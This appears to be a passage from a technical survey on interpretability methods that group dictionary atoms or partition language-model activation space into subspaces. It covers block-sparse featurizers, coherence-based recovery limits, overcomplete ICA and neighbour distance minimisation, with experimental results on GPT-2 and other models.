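A group with more atoms than its feature needs can also represent other features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single group of three atoms. This does not make the reconstruction worse, because three perpendicular directions can represent three separate features just as accurately as one three-dimensional feature.

Another form of merging appeared in crosscoders, dictionaries that describe two models with one shared code but separate atoms for each model. One group often represented a feature found only in the first model together with an unrelated feature found only in the second. A single coefficient would force the two features to be active together and equally strongly, but a group of three can give each feature its own coordinates. Reserving some groups for each model made this merging much rarer.

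Groups of different sizes might solve the merging problem, but when Jerpelea and Ananthram tried them, training did not find the best assignment of features to groups. Their dictionary had 128 single atoms, 38 groups of two and 90 groups of three, and they calculated that the best assignment would have a lower loss than groups of equal size. When they selected groups by norm, most of the selected groups were groups of three, which also captured the one-dimensional features. When they divided each norm by the square root of the group size, single atoms were selected too often. The group lasso has a similar difficulty with groups of different sizes.

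A short calculation suggests why neither rule works. A group of three atoms that contains the direction of a one-dimensional feature has at least as large a norm as a single atom in that direction, and other active features can only increase it. So the plain rule selects the larger group.

A group that holds a three-dimensional feature of length 1 has a norm of 1, which becomes 0.58 after division by $\sqrt3$. If the dictionary also contains three perpendicular single atoms in the same subspace, at least one of them has a response of 0.58 or more on every input, so it ties with the group or beats it.

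Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried subtracting an adjustable amount for each dimension, and penalizing the number of active groups instead of fixing it. Both attempts failed. They believe that a feature settles into a group during the first few passes through the data, and that gradient descent then leaves it there because moving it to another group would raise the loss for a long time.

### Grouping the atoms after training

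Another approach is to train an ordinary SAE and group its atoms afterwards, much as ICA followed by clustering replaces a direct search for subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the two approaches on artificial data, using an SAE with as many parameters as the block-sparse featurizer. They grouped the SAE's atoms by activity statistics, using either ValuePCA or partial correlations, which measure how two atoms vary together after accounting for the other atoms. In one data set the features occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The table shows the average share of variance recovered per feature.

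| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training recovered most of the difference when features were independent. When features were correlated, ValuePCA lost nearly all of its advantage, because atoms from two features that often occur together look much like atoms that span one feature. Partial correlations degraded less, probably because they remove correlations explained by other atoms. Cosine similarity avoids this confusion because it ignores activity, but it fails to group perpendicular atoms that span the same feature.

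## Overcompleteness and unknown groups: where the classical guarantees stop

The classical recovery theorems assume a known dictionary whose groups overlap little, and an algorithm that takes several steps on each input. The dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six atoms in 768 dimensions, with 20 groups active on each token. These numbers are enough to check whether the theorems can apply.

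### A lower limit on overlap

The coherence condition for groups of perpendicular atoms guarantees recovery of $k$ active groups when

$$k < \frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between two groups' subspaces. For 20 active groups, $\mu$ has to be below 1/39, or 0.026.

A crowded space forces some overlap. Suppose there are $K$ groups of $r$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, and let $P_g = V_gV_g^\top$ be the projection onto the subspace of group $g$. Each projection has trace $r$, so their sum $S$ has trace $Kr$. For a given trace, the trace of $S^2$ is smallest when $S$ treats all directions equally, so

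$$\mathrm{tr}(S^2) \ge \frac{(Kr)^2}{n}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(S^2) = Kr + \sum_{g\neq h}\|V_g^\top V_h\|_F^2 .$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|V_g^\top V_h\|_F^2$ is the squared affinity from subspace clustering, a sum of $r$ squared cosines. Dividing by the number of pairs shows that its average is at least

$$\frac{r\,(Kr/n-1)}{K-1} = \frac{6\times 31}{4095} \approx 0.045.$$

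In at least one pair, the six squared cosines therefore sum to at least 0.045, so the largest is at least 0.0076 and $\mu$ is at least 0.087. The condition then guarantees recovery for at most six active groups. The same calculation with $r=1$ applies to a dictionary of 24,576 single atoms.

| | Single atoms | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible $\mu$ | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| Largest guaranteed number of active units | 14 | 6 |
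| Coefficients in those units | 14 | 36 |
| Coefficients in use | 120 | 120 |

Grouping can raise the guarantee from 14 active coefficients to 36, but the dictionary uses 120 at a time. Even 36 is optimistic, because it requires every pair of subspaces to be equally far apart in every direction. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of this space typically have a largest cosine of about 0.15, which would limit the guarantee to three groups. To guarantee 20 active groups, the dictionary could have at most 139 groups, only 11 more than the 128 needed to fill the space.

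The dictionary for Mistral 7B is less crowded, with 4,096 groups of eight atoms in 4,096 dimensions and ten groups active on average. Its $\mu$ could be as low as 0.041, which would allow 12 active groups, so the calculation does not rule out a guarantee. But a guarantee for ten active groups requires $\mu$ below 0.053, and the largest cosine between two random subspaces of this size is typically about 0.08.

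Dalili and Mahdavi assume that the model's true features, which may have fewer dimensions than the groups, satisfy the coherence condition. This does not help much, because choosing one direction from each of 4,096 features gives 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and some pair of them must have a cosine of at least 0.033. The condition then allows at most 15 active features, whatever their dimensions.

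They use the same assumption to extend their lower bound on feature splitting to inputs with several active features, replacing the permitted error $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$. Here $\eta$ bounds the noise, $s$ is the number of active features and $t$ is their maximum length. When $s$ is as large as the assumption allows, $\mu s t$ is about $t/2$. For a circle and one active atom, the lower bound on the number of atoms then stays below a fixed constant, however accurate the reconstruction has to be.

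Even with tighter proofs, some limit would remain, because a vector can have two equally sparse codes. Eldar and colleagues construct a dictionary from two orthonormal bases, the coordinate axes and a basis built from the Fourier transform. For groups of three in 768 dimensions, it has 512 groups and $\mu = 1/16$, so the condition guarantees recovery of up to eight active groups. If every sixteenth group of the first basis is active with the same coefficients, the resulting vector also has a code with 16 active groups in the second basis. No algorithm could tell which of these two codes produced the vector, since they are equally sparse.

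### Typical inputs

That example needs evenly spaced groups with identical coefficients, which would almost never arise by chance. If we require recovery only for most codes, many more groups can be active.

The average overlap shows why. Suppose 20 randomly chosen groups are active, each contributing a vector of length $a$ in a random direction within its subspace. In a dictionary with the smallest possible average overlap, each contribution produces a response in an inactive group with an average squared length of $0.0076a^2$. Contributions in random directions partly cancel, so their squared lengths add up on average, and the total response is typically

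$$\sqrt{20\times0.0076}\;a \approx 0.39a.$$

In the worst-case argument, the lengths are added instead, so the bound on the response is $20\times0.087a = 1.74a$, more than the response of a typical active group. Random subspaces have nearly the same average overlap as the ideal dictionary (0.047 versus 0.045), but their worst pairs overlap far more.

Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank developed this idea into theorems about random block subdictionaries, which contain the atoms of a randomly chosen set of groups. Their conditions use the average overlap between groups and the spectral norm of the whole dictionary, rather than only the overlap of the worst pair. Under these conditions, most sets of groups are far from redundant, and most codes can be recovered.

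Other results for random dictionaries are also favourable. Two codes with 20 active groups each differ in at most 240 coefficients, and any 240 atoms of a generic dictionary in 768 dimensions are linearly independent, so each activation has at most one code this sparse. Huang and Zhang's expression for the number of observations that the group lasso needs, $k + g\ln(m/g)$, gives $120 + 20\ln(4096/20) \approx 226$. The corresponding expression for 120 single atoms gives 639. Both are below 768, but the expressions omit constants, and even a modest constant could push the second above 768.

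Average-case results typically assume that every set of $k$ groups is equally likely to be active and that the coefficients have random signs. Features in text do not activate this way. Suppose a sentence about cooking activates five related features, each with a coefficient of size $a$ and a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction in an inactive group. If their contributions all have the same sign, the inactive group's response is $1.5a$. With random signs, it would typically be about $0.67a$. A small share of bad combinations is harmless if they rarely occur, but they may occur often in the training text.

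### One pass through an encoder

The theorems also describe algorithms that current dictionaries do not use. Block orthogonal matching pursuit compares the groups again after each selection, while the encoder of a trained dictionary ranks them once. Dalili and Mahdavi state that their recovery results do not show whether this single ranking selects the right groups.

In the example with 20 active groups of length $a$, suppose the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary. An inactive group's response norm is typically $0.39a$, but a Gaussian approximation puts the largest among the 4,076 inactive groups at about $0.8a$. Interference also lowers the weakest of the 20 active responses to about $0.8a$. Keeping the 20 groups with the largest response norms would therefore select about one wrong group per input, even with a perfect dictionary and no noise. An active group with half the usual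 length would typically rank below dozens of inactive ones.

Matching pursuit handles the same input more reliably. It chooses an active group first, because the strongest active group has a response of about $1.3a$. Fitting each chosen group removes its interference with the others. Once the algorithm has found 15 of the 20 groups, the strongest inactive response is only about $0.4a$.

Learning a separate encoder matrix may not solve the problem. In the ideal dictionary, the projections add up to a multiple of the identity matrix, so activations with randomly chosen groups vary equally in every direction. The linear estimate of the coefficients with the smallest mean squared error then comes from multiplying the activation by the dictionary's transpose and a constant. A learned encoder can do better by adapting to the data if some features are more common than others or tend to occur together.

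Researchers can measure part of the gap on a trained dictionary by running matching pursuit on the same activations, with the same number of active groups, and comparing the selected groups and reconstruction errors. For SASA on GPT-2, matching pursuit compares each token with the whole dictionary 20 times instead of once. A large difference would show that the encoder is the weak point. Because both methods use the same learned dictionary, they could agree even if the groups are wrong.

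In Fel and colleagues' test on artificial data, errors in the dictionary and the encoder together removed only a few percentage points of each feature's variance. But that test was easier because each input had four active features and there were no more features than dimensions.

### More independent parts than dimensions

ISA can find unknown groups, but only if there are no more components than dimensions. Overcomplete ICA keeps the equation $x = As$ but gives $A$ more columns than rows, so no matrix $W$ can undo the mixing.

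Even so, the distribution of $x$ determines the directions of the columns, as long as the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two columns are parallel. The proof uses the logarithm of the characteristic function, a transform that turns sums of independent variables into sums of functions:

$$\log E\big[e^{i\,t\cdot x}\big] = \sum_j \psi_j(a_j\cdot t).$$

Here $a_j$ is a column of $A$, and $\psi_j$ depends only on the distribution of source $j$. Suppose another model has the same distribution but no column parallel to $a_1$. The two models' sums are then equal for every $t$ considered here. Moving $t$ a small step perpendicular to some other column leaves that column's term unchanged, so subtracting the equation before the step from the equation after it removes the term. Since no other column is parallel to $a_1$, each step can still change $a_1\cdot t$. Repeating this for every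 column except $a_1$ leaves only differences of $\psi_1$, which must be zero for steps of any size, so $\psi_1$ must be a polynomial. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, its degree is at most two, which makes the first source Gaussian and contradicts the assumption.

The result covers only the dictionary, so a method still has to use sparsity to choose the code. Correlations alone are also not enough to find the dictionary, because the covariance matrix of 768-dimensional data has 295,296 distinct entries, while a dictionary of 24,576 atoms has about 18.9 million. There are about 15 billion distinct fourth-order moments, which is enough in principle, but estimating them accurately would take a great deal of data.

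The argument carries over only partly to subspaces. The function for a group depends on all its coordinates, $V_g^\top t$. If the group's subspace meets every other subspace in both models only at the origin, taking the same differences shows that the group is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian group that meets the others in its own model only at the origin must therefore share at least one direction with some group in any rival model. Most features should be non-Gaussian, since a feature that is usually off has a sharp peak at zero. But two different planes can share a direction, so the argument does not rule out a rival model that divides the planes differently. Gutch and Theis proved full uniqueness for decompositions with an invertible mixing matrix, which an overcomplete dictionary does not have.

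### A complete partition of activation space

A decomposition into perpendicular subspaces can still be useful if each subspace holds many overlapping features. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for such subspaces in language models and argue that features can share dimensions with little interference if they never occur together. For instance, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a", so the directions for possible previous words can overlap inside one subspace.

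One experiment trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features were divided into two sets of 20, and at most one feature per set could be active at a time. After training, each set occupied its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other. Inside each subspace, the 20 feature directions overlapped.

Neighbour distance minimisation learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activations, and divides the rotated coordinates into subspaces. Within each subspace, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts $R$ to reduce the distances between them. Suppose one plane contains three features and a perpendicular axis contains two, with at most one feature active in each. In the correct plane, the activations lie along three lines, so each has a close neighbour, whereas in a plane that mixes the two sets, they spread over an area and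 their nearest neighbours are farther away.

The distances also roughly measure entropy, because points in a low-entropy distribution lie close together. Reducing the distances therefore lowers the sum of the subspaces' entropies, which is the goal of ISA, and does not require choosing a density for the subspaces.

The method also chooses the subspace sizes. For GPT-2 small it starts with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, divided by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs above a threshold and trains until none remain. The number of subspaces depends on the threshold. With the largest neighbour search and the longer of two training schedules, a threshold of 0.02 gave nine subspaces in each of four layers, and 0.05 gave between 12 and 15. The word embeddings of Oyama and colleagues posed the same difficulty,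 since weak dependence between components had no natural cutoff.

Huang and Hahn tested the partitions on two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small finds the answer. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. They replaced the coordinates in one subspace at a time with those from a prompt that differed in a single piece of information, such as the starting year, and measured the effect on the answer. If the partition is good, most of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single one has all of it.

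| Partition | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE atoms | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.21 |

On the task with years, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points, and replacing the next most important one lowered it by 5.4. The results were less clear for the name of the person who gives the drink, where the raw effects had a Gini coefficient of 0.50, against 0.74 for the SAE clusters. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers tried 24 settings and reported the one with the best average on these same tests. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

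Huang and Hahn then applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Asked to repeat the field, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. To disable the learned answer, they ran a prompt with an invented name in both places and copied one subspace of the resulting activations into the original run. Copying a 256-dimensional subspace made Qwen always choose the answer from the prompt. Copying the same subspace from a prompt that disabled the other source hardly changed the answers. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the partition separates the two processes, even though nobody had mapped beforehand how these models solve the task.

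To interpret the subspaces, Huang and Hahn used about 1.2 million activations to look for inputs with similar positions in the same subspace. Of the 11 subspaces after layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), five mainly held information about the last few words, in slightly different forms. Four others were for the previous word, position in the text, repetition and topic, respectively. They found no clear meaning for the remaining two. In one of these, almost all activations pointed in nearly the same direction and differed mainly in length.

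These subspaces have 32 to 128 dimensions, while the plane of the weekdays has two. The method starts with 32-dimensional subspaces and only merges them, so it cannot isolate a two-dimensional feature. Huang and Hahn suspect that models also use much smaller subspaces, for example for sentiment, and leave finer partitions to future work. A partition also fails when whole sets of features overlap. In the small network, the subspaces were less perpendicular when each set was inactive 75% of the time. With four sets in ten dimensions, two of the sets shared space.

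### Features that occur together

Most of these methods assume independence, which language constantly violates. Huang and Hahn expected their method to merge attributes such as a city's country and continent because the two share so much information. Merging them would be correct by the standard of independence, but an interpretability researcher might want to change the country while keeping the continent.

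How co-occurrence affects overlap depends on the model. If Huang and Hahn's argument is right, features that often occur together should be nearly perpendicular, because overlap would corrupt both. Interference between active groups would then be smaller than random choices suggest. But features that never occur together could overlap heavily, so an active group would produce strong responses in its inactive alternatives. A one-pass encoder would tend to select these by mistake unless the dictionary put the alternatives in one group.

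Perpendicular subspaces can also hold dependent information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token combined one output from every process, giving 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the data identified the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process in its own subspace takes ten in total. When the processes were independent, about ten dimensions held 95% of the variance in the model's activations.

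Representing each process in its own subspace loses no predictive information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that they evolve independently once the tokens are known. This is weaker than the statistical independence that ISA requires. In another experiment, the behaviour of each process depended on the outputs of earlier ones, so their hidden states were correlated even though the processes were conditionally independent. The transformers again used separate perpendicular subspaces. An algorithm that looks for statistically independent subspaces is not guaranteed to find these, because it penalizes the dependence between them.

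When Shai and colleagues broke conditional independence as well, the models still used separate subspaces early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and gradually added dimensions later. This is evidence that training favours separate subspaces even when the data do not divide exactly into independent parts. The evidence comes from small models and known processes with three-dimensional hidden states, so it does not show how many subspaces a large language model uses or how far they overlap.
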